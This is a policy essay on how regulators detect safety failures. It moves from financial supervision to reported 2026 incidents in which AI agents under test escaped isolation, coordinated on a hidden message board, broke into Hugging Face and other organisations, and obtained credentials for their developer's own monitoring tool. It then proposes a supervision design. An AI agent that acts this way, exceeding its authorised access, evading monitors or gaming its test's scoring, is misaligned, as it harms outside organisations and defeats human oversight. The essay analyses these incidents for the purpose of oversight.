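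Germany abolished the two-tier system. Since January 2022, BaFin alone has examined listed companies' accounts, with stronger powers to investigate suspected fraud. It has also restricted its employees' share trading. Abolishing the two-tier system removed the handover between BaFin and FREP, but it did not solve the problem of teams inside BaFin not talking to one another.

The Federal Reserve promised faster and more forceful supervision after Silicon Valley Bank failed, but in late 2025, under new leadership, it told examiners to concentrate on material financial risks and spend less time on firms' procedures and paperwork. This could help if it stops dozens of minor findings from hiding a major one. It could also lead examiners to wait until a weakness shows up in a bank's finances, when there is less time to fix it.

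There is little evidence on whether any of these changes work. The FCA had firms amend or withdraw fewer than 600 advertisements in 2021 and nearly 20,000 in 2024. It intervenes more often, but these figures don't show whether it would now recognize a fraud behind the advertisements. ESMA's follow-up report on Germany covers the implementation of its recommendations, according to PwC Plus' *ESMA publishes its follow-up report to the Fast Track Peer Review*, but a regulator can implement every recommendation and still miss the next fraud.

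A better test would be to search the regulator's records for earlier warnings each time a firm collapses or causes serious harm. The regulator could then publish how many warnings it had received, how long each had waited for a decision, and how many it had closed without checking them. If the new procedures work, fewer failures should follow a warning that was closed unchecked, and the delays should get shorter. The regulator should include smaller failures, because large ones are so rare that it would otherwise wait decades for an answer.

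## How the 2026 AI agent incidents came to light

In 2026, AI agents at several developers got into other organizations' computer systems without being told to. Enough dates are public to see roughly who noticed each incident and how long the news took to reach people outside the developer.

| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | When the developer knew | When outsiders learned of it | Lag |
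|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | July 11–13 | Hugging Face | July 20 | OpenAI told Hugging Face on July 20 and the public on July 21 | 9 days |
| An OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | June 18 | Unclear | August | OpenAI told the Australian government on September 10 | 84 days |
| Anthropic models breach three organizations | From April | Apparently Anthropic | By July 30 | Anthropic told the public on July 30 | 3 to 4 months for the earliest |
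| Google's Gemini incidents | May | Unclear | Unclear | Google confirmed them in September, after press reports | 3 to 5 months |

The lag is the time from the start of each incident until the developer told a victim, an authority or the public. OpenAI published most of the Hugging Face dates itself. The other rows are less certain because Anthropic may have told its victims before it told the public, and the Medicare and Google dates are provisional.

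The lag was shortest in the only case where the victim is known to have noticed the attack. Four cases are too few to prove much, and the table leaves out undiscovered incidents.

### Warnings inside OpenAI before the attack

Hugging Face runs a website where developers share AI models and datasets. In July, OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of two of its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable prototype that it did not intend to release. The tests ran in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet.

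OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes several signs of trouble before and after the attack. The company described another in an August talk, which Willison (2026) turned into a list of dates in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | A team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | Nothing that stopped the activity |
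| June 27 | A security tool flagged suspicious network activity, and staff traced it to agents in a hacking test | On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop |
| July 5 | After an outage, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal software service | OpenAI took the service offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and resumed hacking tests on July 7 |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had attacked it | OpenAI asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI |
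| July 19 | Staff detected suspicious activity in OpenAI's own systems | OpenAI investigated, and linked the activity to Hugging Face the next day |

The on-call staff could have stopped the test on June 27, which was 32 days after agents gained internet access without permission. OpenAI took another 23 days to work out what was happening and begin to contain it. A regulator that looked only at the nine days between the attack and OpenAI's call to Hugging Face would miss most of the delay.

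As at the financial regulators, people who had part of the information did not get it to the people in charge. Some staff knew about the message board in May, and others in June. But OpenAI writes that in early July the leaders responsible for incident response did not realize the board existed or how much it mattered.

The alerts were also easy to explain away, because an agent in a hacking test is supposed to look like a hacker. The more useful question was whether the agents had reached anything outside the test. By June 27 the staff knew that the agents were using an internal service to move through the network, which should have been enough to stop the test until someone understood why.

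A quarterly count of unresolved alerts would not have revealed this, because staff had looked into the June 27 alert and reached a decision. An outsider would have had to read the file on that alert and ask why the test continued.

OpenAI acknowledges that some of these early signals "could have triggered an earlier response," but says that it is judging with hindsight. That defense is fairly good for May, when the agents' behavior was new. It is weaker for July 5, when staff knew that their systems had been compromised. Staff fixed the flaws they knew about and restarted the tests two days later, and the agents found other flaws.

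Stopping one test in June might not have prevented the attack, because agents in several later tests took part in it. OpenAI would probably have had to halt all its hacking tests until it had investigated the message board.

OpenAI also tested the models without the automatic review it uses for released models. OpenAI argues in its report that those safeguards would have identified the attack as unsafe. KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI admitted it had not monitored its agents in ways its own researchers considered important.

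### What Hugging Face could find out alone

Hugging Face detected the attack and ended it two days later, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*, which cites the Wall Street Journal. Hugging Face reported the intrusion to law enforcement and published an account on July 16. It could tell that the attacker was an autonomous AI agent but not whose agent it was, as The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* explains.

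OpenAI connected the trouble in its own systems to the attack on Hugging Face partly by luck. While investigating that trouble, it found Hugging Face credentials that its agents had collected, and on July 20 it asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face replied that it had already done so because the attacker had used them. According to Willison, this was when OpenAI realized that the two were the same incident.

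Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that during the missing days, on July 19, the agents exploited another weakness and went on to gain administrator access to part of OpenAI's cloud systems. They could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring tool. If someone had sent the details of the attack to every frontier developer on July 16 and asked each to search its records, OpenAI might have found its agents before they gained this access.

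The stolen monitoring credentials also raise the possibility that an AI system could tamper with the instruments monitoring it, which a refinery or power plant cannot do. An AI regulator therefore needs some records that neither the company's managers nor its models can alter.

Hugging Face is an AI company with security staff, so it was unusually well equipped to detect an intrusion by AI agents. A school or a small clinic would be less likely to notice an intruder, and even less likely to recognize it as an AI agent. The agents also got into systems used by a customer of Modal Labs, a cloud company, and into the account of a user of another service that OpenAI has not named. The public learned about these cases from OpenAI.

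### Old records that nobody had searched

Much of what the public knows comes from developers that reviewed their own logs. While investigating the July attack, OpenAI found that its agents had been misusing Hugging Face accounts since May. The agents had found users' login tokens on the open web and used some to create a repository on the site. OpenAI says it has no evidence that this was connected to the July attack. OpenAI described the episode in its report of August 26, three months after the event.

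Anthropic disclosed its three breaches nine days after OpenAI's first announcement. According to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026), the breaches happened in badly configured tests dating back to April, and one model published a malicious software package that ran on 15 systems. Meta also reported that its models had hacked real systems during testing. The timing suggests that OpenAI's announcement prompted both companies to look for incidents, or at least to disclose them.

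If so, the evidence of Anthropic's earliest breach had been available for about three months before anyone had a reason to search for it. A routine search would have been faster. The formula for audits also applies to log searches. If a developer searches its logs every month, and each search finds 60 percent of the incidents still undiscovered, the mean lag is about five weeks, less than half the 84 days in the Medicare case.

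A search can find only what the logs contain, and the company decides how thoroughly to search. OpenAI has disclosed more incidents than its competitors, but this does not show that its agents are worse, because it has also faced subpoenas, outside investigators and months of press attention.

Journalists and independent researchers also brought incidents to light. Reuters' *California takes OpenAI to court over rogue AI behaviour* reports that developers often disclosed break-ins weeks or months late, and in some cases only after independent researchers had found them. Google's confirmation in September followed press reports. A regulator would want to know whether Google had known about the incidents since May and stayed silent until the press reported them, which would be a problem of honesty, or whether its monitors had missed what the press found, which would be a problem of monitoring.

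On September 16, OpenAI published a framework for disclosing such incidents and promised to lean toward openness "even when significance is uncertain." The promise is broader than the reporting duties in the state laws, but it is voluntary, and outsiders cannot check whether OpenAI keeps it unless they learn about incidents from another source.

### The dates METR was asked to examine

METR and Redwood Research published the only independent report on the Hugging Face attack, which came out the same day as OpenAI's own report. They found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated from one another, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They judged that the agents were trying mainly to work out how the test was scored, and less to steal the answers.

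These findings show the agents' behavior much more clearly than Hugging Face could have from its side. But Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) points out that OpenAI had asked the two groups to look only at July 7 to July 13. That week includes the attack but not the warnings of May 26, June 27 and July 5, or OpenAI's response from July 16 onward.

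OpenAI is therefore the main public source on how it handled the warnings. Its account is detailed and in places unflattering, which counts in its favor. Still, no outsider has reported checking whether staff noticed other signs, who decided on June 27 that the test could continue, or what they knew at the time. METR and Redwood's 91 pages are mostly about the models, but a regulator would have at least as many questions about the managers. An investigator with legal powers could also have chosen its own dates, while assessors who depend on an invitation usually can't.

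### What state investigators obtained

State officials began asking questions only after OpenAI disclosed the attack, so they did not detect it, but they could demand information that nobody else could get. In August, Alabama's attorney general issued a subpoena to find out whether OpenAI had broken consumer protection laws. Alabama Attorney General's *Attorney General Marshall Launches Investigation Into OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) also describes a letter in which a coalition of states told OpenAI to stop the tests that had led to the hacking until it could show that the tests were under control.

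The states sometimes got basic facts wrong. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes the coalition's 15 states as responding to an experimental model that OpenAI had "released" in July. OpenAI says the model was an internal prototype that it had no plans to release. The difference matters because many legal duties begin only when a developer releases a model.

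California opened a formal investigation in September and served its own subpoena at the end of the month. The state says OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. KPBS reports that this is more than the company had disclosed publicly and more than outside researchers had found.

It seems to have obtained little else. *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026) quotes the state's complaint that OpenAI answered with "a smattering of publicly available information," blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages. OpenAI says it has worked constructively with the attorney general and will continue to.

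The number is hard to interpret without descriptions of the incidents. An agent that opened a forbidden web page and an agent that broke into a hospital might each count as one loss of control. OpenAI also has not disclosed how many tests it ran or over what period. If the dates, causes and consequences were public, 80 incidents would be enough to look for patterns, such as whether most came from one kind of test.

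### California's lawsuit

On November 16, 2026, California sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls, in San Francisco Superior Court. It was the first state to sue over the cyberattacks. The state makes two main claims:

- OpenAI broke California's Unfair Competition Law, partly by misleading the public about how safely it tests its models.
- OpenAI created a public nuisance, which here means a danger to the public and a disruption to organizations and services in the state.

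In *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026), the California Attorney General accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing and testing advanced models without adequate safeguards and monitoring. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the state also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped, while assuring the public that it tested them under strict controls and constant oversight. The state also accuses the company of obstructing the state's investigation and discouraging employees from speaking up about safety.

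OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since July. He pointed to its technical report, the independent report it had commissioned, stronger safeguards, and its notices to affected organizations. OpenAI also objects that the state is singling it out when every major developer has found similar behavior in its own models.

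None of the allegations has been tested in court, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

The allegation about warning signs looks strong because OpenAI's own report lists them. It is harder to judge whether those signs made the attack "entirely foreseeable," as the state claims. By July 5, OpenAI could have foreseen that its agents would try again to get out of the test environment. It is less clear that staff could have foreseen an attack on another company that lasted more than two days. Agents had already misused Hugging Face accounts in May, but OpenAI's report does not make clear whether anyone at OpenAI knew this before the attack.

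OpenAI's point about its competitors is true. If several developers lost control of their agents, the problem may be hard to solve, and a court could weigh that in OpenAI's favor when deciding what care was reasonable. But that difficulty would not excuse a false assurance to the public about constant oversight.

None of the press accounts of the suit mentions SB 53, but the state could still cite a breach of it under the Unfair Competition Law, which, as Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) explains, covers illegal as well as fraudulent practices. The two claims in the press accounts have an advantage for the state because neither depends on SB 53's high threshold for a reportable incident.

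The state seeks civil penalties of $2,500 per violation. If the court counted each of 80 losses of control as one violation, the total would be $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. The total would be higher if the court counted every misleading statement or every customer who relied on one. The state's other demands matter more: the Associated Press reports that it wants OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the risky ones. A court order could require better monitoring and more secure test environments, and a judge could punish the company for ignoring it.

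A lawsuit may also reveal information that the subpoena did not. If the case goes ahead, the state can ask the court to order OpenAI to hand over documents and to let the state's lawyers question OpenAI employees under oath. This could take years, and the court might keep much of the material sealed.

### Channels with no visible result

No published account of the Hugging Face attack credits a statutory incident report or a whistleblower tool with revealing anything. This is only weak evidence that those channels failed, because both are confidential. OpenAI may have filed reports that the public cannot see, and an employee may have alerted the attorney general, who would have good reason not to disclose this.

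The Office of Emergency Services may not have received a report on each of the 80 incidents. In its lawsuit, the state complains that OpenAI has withheld details of "the full universe of incidents known to the company," and the attorney general would have had less need to ask for them if the office already had all the reports. Most of the incidents probably did not meet the law's definition. Alternatively, the two offices may not have shared what they knew.

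The European AI Office could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until August 2, three weeks after the attack, though the reporting duties already applied. OpenAI could also have argued that the rules did not cover the prototype that did most of the hacking, because it was never on the market.

In principle, a whistleblower could have alerted regulators sooner than any other source. In late May, more than six weeks before the attack, an internal team saw agents using the message board and reaching the internet. But the team may have regarded this as a fault in the test environment, and the law might not have protected anyone who reported it. SB 53 protects warnings about catastrophic risk, and at that stage the agents had done little visible harm.

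A regulator might not have understood such a tip either. An official who read in May that some AI agents were leaving each other notes on a company server could easily have given the report low priority. To see why it mattered, the official would have needed to know that the agents were supposed to be isolated from one another, and to ask OpenAI what else the agents had reached.

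## A worked design for frontier AI developers

The design below illustrates how one regulator could combine these channels to oversee six frontier developers. Its deadlines, staff numbers and costs are assumptions, and a real regulator would have to revise them after a year or two of use.

The regulator could enter a developer's offices, read its records and question its staff without first alleging an offense. These powers would also cover models used only internally. The regulator could order a developer to suspend a test, a release or an internal use of a model for up to a week, or longer with a court's approval.

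| Failure | Target lag | Main channel | Independent second channel | Trigger | First response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer does not follow its safety framework | 2 weeks | Supervisors compare each week's decisions with the framework | Employees' tips to the regulator | A required step is missing, or a manager waived it | Ask for the decision record and the reasons within three working days |
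| Unreported internal deployment | 6 weeks | Monthly list of models in internal use, checked against access records | Cloud companies' bills and electricity meters | Computing use is over 5 percent more than declared projects explain | Have the developer account for the difference within a week |
| Agents act outside their authorized scope | 1 day | Copies of serious alerts from the developer's monitors and security tools | Reports from organizations that agents attack | An agent reaches a system outside its task or test | Suspend the activity, preserve the logs and search for related cases |
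| Weak protection of model weights | 5 weeks | Monthly surprise break-in tests by hired experts | Reports from security researchers and intelligence agencies | Testers could have copied the weights | Close the route within 48 hours and check whether anyone has used it |
| Pressure on safety staff | 3 months | Confidential interviews with a random sample each quarter | Records of dismissals and overruled objections, checked with former staff | One credible account of pressure, or the dismissal of someone who had raised a concern | Interview more staff off site and request a year of personnel decisions |

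The target lags are averages, and most assume that each check finds about 60 percent of the failures still open. On that assumption, a monthly break-in test has a mean lag of about five weeks. Unreported deployments get an extra week because cloud companies send their bills after the month ends. Agents need a much shorter target because the attack on Hugging Face was over in about two days.

The paired channels depend on different people. Managers can leave a model off the list of internal deployments, but they cannot easily get a cloud company to change its bill. A developer that owns its data centers receives no cloud bills, so the regulator would have to rely on electricity meters. In either case, a secret project that used less than 5 percent of the company's computing power would not set off the trigger.

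The success of the interviews depends on how many people are willing to talk. If one in ten safety employees has come under pressure and half of those would admit it, 20 random interviews have a 64 percent chance of reaching at least one who will. Quarterly rounds would detect the pressure after just over three months on average. Random selection also protects informants, because managers cannot tell which of the 20 reported it.

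Serious alerts have to be few enough for people to read. If one developer sent 200 a week and each took 15 minutes to review, they would take 50 hours, which is more than one supervisor works in a week. At 2,000 a week, they would occupy almost the whole team. The feed should carry only alerts that suggest an agent has gone outside its task or test, and supervisors should sample the rest.

The design adopts the proposal in *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) that an audit's conclusions should lapse when the facts behind them change. If supervisors have accepted a developer's safeguards for a model that writes code, and the developer then gives the model access to its security settings, the acceptance lapses until somebody checks again. The developer has to report such changes in advance, so that nobody relies on a finding from March to judge a system that has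 changed by June.

### Ninety supervisors and who pays for them

The regulator would assign 15 supervisors to each of the six developers, for a total of 90. A team might have four people on agents and monitoring, three on internal deployments and computing, three on security, two on the safety framework, two on interviews and tips, and a leader. Another 30 people would work centrally. Five of them would be engineers working in shifts, so that one is always on duty, and the others would handle complaints, legal work, data and comparisons between developers.

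| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| 90 supervisors | $500,000 each, including overheads | $45 million |
| 30 central staff | $500,000 each, including overheads | $15 million |
| 72 break-in tests | $100,000 each | $7.2 million |
| Secure offices, storage and computing | A rough guess | $10 million |
| Total | | $77.2 million |

That is about $13 million per developer. If the regulator had to spend $800,000 a person to compete for engineers, the total would rise to $113 million. According to the Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405* (2025), California's Government Operations Agency expected to spend $5 million to $10 million a year on a much smaller task, an early version of a scheme to enroll AI auditors and take reports of their misconduct.

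A fee on developers could provide much of the money. An equal fee of $13 million each would be unfair to smaller companies, since it would take 2.6 percent of revenue from a developer that earns $500 million and 0.06 percent from one that earns $20 billion. If the six had combined revenue of $100 billion, a fee of 0.08 percent of revenue would cover the whole budget. The law should set the rate, so that developers cannot bargain over it with the officials who supervise them. Taxpayers should probably fund a fixed part of the budget, because otherwise the regulator would lose money whenever a developer left its jurisdiction, and might be lenient to keep developers from leaving.

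### California's November recommendations

California has come closest to proposing something similar. On November 18, Governor Newsom presented *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report that the Government Operations Agency produced with the Office of Emergency Services and four outside experts. Random Lengths News reports that the state would set baseline standards and developers would have to undergo independent testing and verification during training, development and deployment. In 2024, Newsom had vetoed a bill that included outside audits and a way to shut models down, according to CalMatters.

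The verifiers would be state-licensed private organizations. According to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, they would make ongoing assessments, have sufficient access to the models, and give state regulators their unredacted findings. This would probably do more for detection than anything else in the report, because the state would see what OpenAI's current assessors can show only to OpenAI, including results on internal models.

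Private verifiers can recruit engineers more easily than a government agency, but they need to stay on good terms with their clients. According to CalMatters, Rif Saurous of METR told a state senate hearing that evaluators are "under soft pressure to maintain good relationships" with AI companies. The recommendations suggest that state officials might assign evaluations instead of letting developers hire their own evaluators. The Gujarat experiment supports that idea, because auditors became more truthful after researchers assigned them at random and paid them from a common fund.

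Other recommendations would strengthen particular channels:

- Developers would report critical safety incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days. Al Bayan's *كاليفورنيا تتحرك لانتزاع زر إيقاف الذكاء الاصطناعي من الشركات* adds that they would have 24 hours for imminent catastrophic risks.
- The state would expand the range of incidents that developers must report.
- Whistleblower protection would cover contractors and former employees.
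- Developers would disclose how much computing they use to automate AI development.

Widening the range of reportable incidents matters more than shortening the deadline, because under the present definition a developer might never have to report a break-in by an AI agent. Protecting contractors would close a gap in SB 53. The computing figures would help regulators detect unreported internal deployments, if someone checks the figures against bills or meters.

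The report also recommends letting the state order a developer to shut down a model. Officials would need compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophic threat or a serious risk that humans would lose control. The order would take effect at once, though the developer could challenge it in court. Officials would have to use the least restrictive measure that removed the danger. Independent testers would regularly check that the shutdown procedures work. According to Al Bayan, the report acknowledges that models already running on outside servers would be hard to disable.

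This power lets an official act on a failure but does not help anyone notice one. Its conditions are strict, as they should be for a shutdown. They would probably have ruled out any order in June 2026, when OpenAI's agents were moving through its internal network but had not yet attacked Hugging Face. An official at that point needed a smaller power, such as the power to suspend a group of tests for a week.

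None of the recommendations is binding. Legislators can introduce bills when they return on December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has said he will work with them on incident reporting and shutdown powers.

### Verifiers that nobody has to hire

California already has two laws on outside assessment, both from September 2026. Neither requires a developer to be assessed.

*SB 813* (CalMatters, 2026) creates a category of approved assessors called independent verification organizations. The Government Operations Agency has until January 1, 2028 to publish the criteria for approving them and the procedures for suspending them. Developers may pay a verifier at market rates, but payment cannot depend on the result. Each verifier must report every year to the agency and the legislature on its methods and funding, but it need not report what it found at any developer.

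AB 1405 regulates auditors who check whether a company's internal controls satisfy state law. From January 1, 2029, nobody may sell such an audit without registering with the state. The bill (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026) bars auditors from evaluating their own work and from assigning anyone who held a responsible job in the audited area within the past year. The auditor must give the company a report that lists any important gaps in the evidence or access the auditor received, and must keep the supporting documents for ten years.

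On their own, these laws would detect very few safety failures. But they could make later requirements work better by creating a supply of assessors whose qualifications the state has checked. AB 1405 also gives auditors' employees a protected way to report an auditor that breaks the rules, which could expose a firm that approves whatever its clients do. Newsom has ordered agencies to carry out both laws faster than the statutes require.

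California has considered compulsory audits several times. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required one every year and sent the results to the attorney general, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813* (2026). The same analysis describes the Great American AI Act, a federal draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June 2026. It would require large developers to hire a licensed verifier twice a year and would send the results to a federal center. If each audit catches 60 percent of open failures, moving from one audit a year to two cuts the mean time to detect a failure from 14 months to seven. Seven months is still far too long when the failure is an agent breaking into another company.

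The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary, so a signatory that limited an evaluator to harmless subjects would not break any law. The accord could still help a regulator a little, because a company that has publicly accepted outside evaluation will find it awkward to argue that evaluation is impossible.

### Four levels of assurance

"Verification" can mean anything from three weeks of outside testing to permanent monitoring. Brundage and colleagues propose four levels so that people who rely on an audit know how much it can establish.

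| Level | Length and access | What it can detect | What it would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weeks to a few months; outside tests of a model, company documents and some interviews | Dangerous abilities that standard tests reveal; glaring gaps in documents | Differences between documents and practice; undisclosed systems; any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2 | Months; samples of logs, computing records and interviews across the company | Negligence; broken policies in the areas examined; selective use of test results | Problems in areas not sampled; secret training runs | $1 million or more |
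| 3 | Several years; all models, decisions and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Most concealment; undisclosed major training runs | Very sophisticated deception that compromises the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4 | Continuous; several audit teams, surprise inspections, tamper-evident records and hardware checks | Deliberate deception, including fairly small secret runs | Entirely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

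Brundage and colleagues say their cost estimates are very uncertain. They recommend level 1 for frontier AI in general, and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. In January 2026 they thought level 3 might be possible by early 2027 and level 4 by late 2027, if significant investment began soon.

A level 1 audit would catch almost none of the five failures the design covers, since the auditor largely accepts what the company says about itself. Level 2 could find a safety framework that staff ignore, or basic security failures, if the auditor happened to sample the right area. Detecting an undeclared internal model generally takes level 3. The design is intended to reach roughly that level and includes surprise inspections from level 4, but it has nothing like level 4's hardware checks, which would let auditors confirm from the chips what a data center has been computing.

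California's recommendations would need to specify an audit level. A law that required "continuing assessment" without describing auditors' access could produce a series of level 1 audits that assess the model accurately but provide no information about the company.

### The design and the Hugging Face attack

In late May 2026, an OpenAI team saw agents using an improvised message board and reaching the internet without permission. The design would have required a report to the regulator within a day, because the agents were acting outside their scope. The regulator probably would not have received one, because the tests ran without the automatic review that might have raised an alert, and the team may have thought the behavior was only a fault in the test environment.

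Supervisors might have noticed the missing monitoring before then if they had asked for a list of everything the monitors did not cover. Hacking tests with highly capable models should have stood out on that list, provided OpenAI had included them.

The design would have had a better chance on June 27, when a security tool flagged the agents' network activity. The duty engineer would have received a copy of the alert and could have ordered a suspension on June 28, 13 days before the attack. But the engineer would have had to stop all the hacking tests because of one alert that OpenAI's own staff considered tolerable.

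As a rough guess, the June alert would have had an 80 percent chance of reaching the regulator, the engineer a 60 percent chance of seeing why it mattered, and the order a 50 percent chance of covering every hacking test. Together, these give the design a 24 percent chance of preventing the attack. On July 5, staff found that someone had taken administrator control of an internal service, which was much harder to explain away. If we raise the three guesses to 90, 80 and 70 percent for this second opportunity, the chance is 50 percent. If the two opportunities were independent, the design would have had about a 62 percent chance of preventing the attack. The real chance would be lower, because an official who had accepted OpenAI's explanation in June would be inclined to accept it again in July.

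If prevention had failed, the regulator would have sent the details of Hugging Face's July 16 account to all six developers and given them 24 hours to search their records. OpenAI could then have found its agents on July 17 instead of July 20, before they gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems.

The design would still have failed in other respects. It does not make test environments more secure. It also relies on alerts from systems that agents may be able to reach, such as the monitoring tool whose credentials OpenAI's agents could read. Immediately copying each alert to storage that the developer's systems cannot change would protect existing alerts, but it would not help if agents prevented an alert from being created.

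### Burden and secrecy

Developers would object to the time this takes. If each supervisor used ten hours of employees' time a week, a team of 15 would take up almost four full-time jobs' worth of work, which is little for a company with thousands of employees. Delays from suspensions could be more disruptive. If the six developers together had about seven false alarms a year and each led to a two-day suspension, the industry would lose about 14 days of particular tests or uses. The losses would grow quickly if officials suspended whole programs out of caution, so the regulator should publish how often it orders suspensions and how many turn out to be unnecessary.

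The complaint about overlapping rules is more reasonable. A large developer may soon answer to California, New York, Illinois and the EU, each with its own forms. SB 813 directs the Government Operations Agency to accept, where practicable, audits that companies have prepared for similar requirements elsewhere. Regulators under this design should likewise accept quarterly figures and incident reports prepared for other jurisdictions, as long as every regulator receives its own copy.

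The security objection is stronger, because supervisors give spies more people to target. Brundage and colleagues list precautions from other fields. Auditors can work on monitored devices, and each can be given access to only part of the operation. Companies considering a merger use "clean teams," whose members see the other side's secrets but take no part in decisions where that knowledge would create a conflict of interest. Software that lets an evaluator test a model without either side seeing the other's secrets is less mature. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute have tried one such system, but only on small models outside normal use.

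In this design, model weights never leave the developer, and the results of break-in tests stay on its premises. The central office receives the time of an alert, the model and the system it reached, but not the code or conversation involved. Sharing information still carries some risk, which the regulator should accept only when the information helps it detect safety failures. It has little need to know, for instance, how a developer designs its models.

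### Too few experts

The California Chamber of Commerce opposed an earlier version of SB 813 that would have created a seven-member commission to set AI safety standards. It said no seven people could have the expertise to judge standards for every industry that uses AI. Lawmakers dropped the commission and gave its work to the Government Operations Agency, which must consult outside working groups. The Chamber and other trade groups also called the present supply of AI auditing "virtually non-existent" in a letter about AB 1405.

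The objection is weaker for a regulator of six companies that do similar work, but finding 120 suitable people would still be hard. The regulator could start with five supervisors per developer, or 30 in all, and assign them to agents and model weights, where failures can do harm fastest. It could also hire specialists for short projects. Brundage and colleagues suggest people who recently left AI companies could work on narrow technical questions under a lead auditor with no ties to those companies.

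Relying on private auditors instead would risk making them too dependent on each developer's fees. In other industries, a common benchmark for independence is that an auditor should get no more than 10 or 15 percent of its fees from any one client. An auditor that served only the six developers, and earned the same from each, would get nearly 17 percent of its fees from each one. It would need other clients, or the state would have to collect the fees and pay the auditor itself.

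### Moving work elsewhere

A developer could respond to supervision by moving abroad. It is unlikely to move to avoid a $13 million bill, since relocating hundreds of researchers would cost more and some would resign, but it might move to avoid delays. It could also keep its headquarters where it is and run its riskiest tests through a foreign subsidiary.

The law can limit this by applying to any company that sells a frontier model in the jurisdiction, along with its whole corporate group. The EU's rules already apply to developers that offer models there, wherever they train them. A regulator could then refuse to accept a safety framework unless its supervisors could examine the tests behind it, including those run in another country. This works only if the developer wants access to the market, so it would put little pressure on a company that used its best model only for its own research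 abroad.

A national regulator would therefore be in a stronger position than a state regulator, and an agreement between the United States and the EU would strengthen regulators further. California can do more than its size suggests while most of the leading developers have their staff there, but each new restriction gives them some reason to open their next office elsewhere.

### Fines smaller than the gain

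The economist Gary Becker argued in 1968 that the decision to break a law depends partly on the expected penalty, which is the chance of punishment multiplied by its size. As in the inspection game, a fine F deters a violation only if pF exceeds the gain g, where p is the company's chance of having to pay the fine.

Becker's reasoning implies that a government can deter violations either by catching more of them or by punishing them more heavily. Raising fines usually costs the government less than hiring more inspectors. However, SB 53 caps California's fines at $1 million per violation, which a company with $20 billion in annual revenue takes in about every 26 minutes.

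If such a company could increase its revenue by half a percent, or $100 million, by skipping a required safety test and releasing a model before a competitor, then, ignoring the company's costs, the fine needed to deter it would be $1 billion if the chance of punishment were 10 percent, and $200 million if it were 50 percent. Even if punishment were certain, the fine would have to exceed $100 million, so better detection cannot make up for a $1 million maximum unless the state can prove more than a hundred separate violations. The EU's maximum for this company would be $600 million, which is enough if the chance of punishment is above one in six.

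Courts could also take back what the company gained, as California is asking in its lawsuit against OpenAI. If the company loses its gain, g, and also pays the fine whenever it is punished, the fine needs to exceed only g(1 − p)/p, where p is the chance of punishment. For a $100 million gain and a 50 percent chance of punishment, that threshold is $100 million instead of $200 million. With SB 53's maximum fine of $1 million, the chance of punishment would have to be above 99 percent.

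The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection called SB 53 "a very light-touch approach" that depends on transparency, and the law was never meant to rely mainly on fines. Publicity about violations can hurt a company that sells to cautious businesses. But press accounts of the November recommendations do not mention larger fines. Without them, companies could still profit from violations that the new verifiers document.

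Very large fines give a company more reason to hide what it has done, so the penalty for a false report would have to rise with them. Fines also do little about the worst cases, because a company that caused a catastrophe might be unable to pay for it, and the managers who took the risk might have left years earlier.

The power to suspend a release avoids some of these difficulties. In the example, the $100 million comes from reaching the market before a competitor. If supervisors learn of the skipped test in time and hold the release until the company runs it, the company loses most of that gain, whatever a court later decides about a fine.
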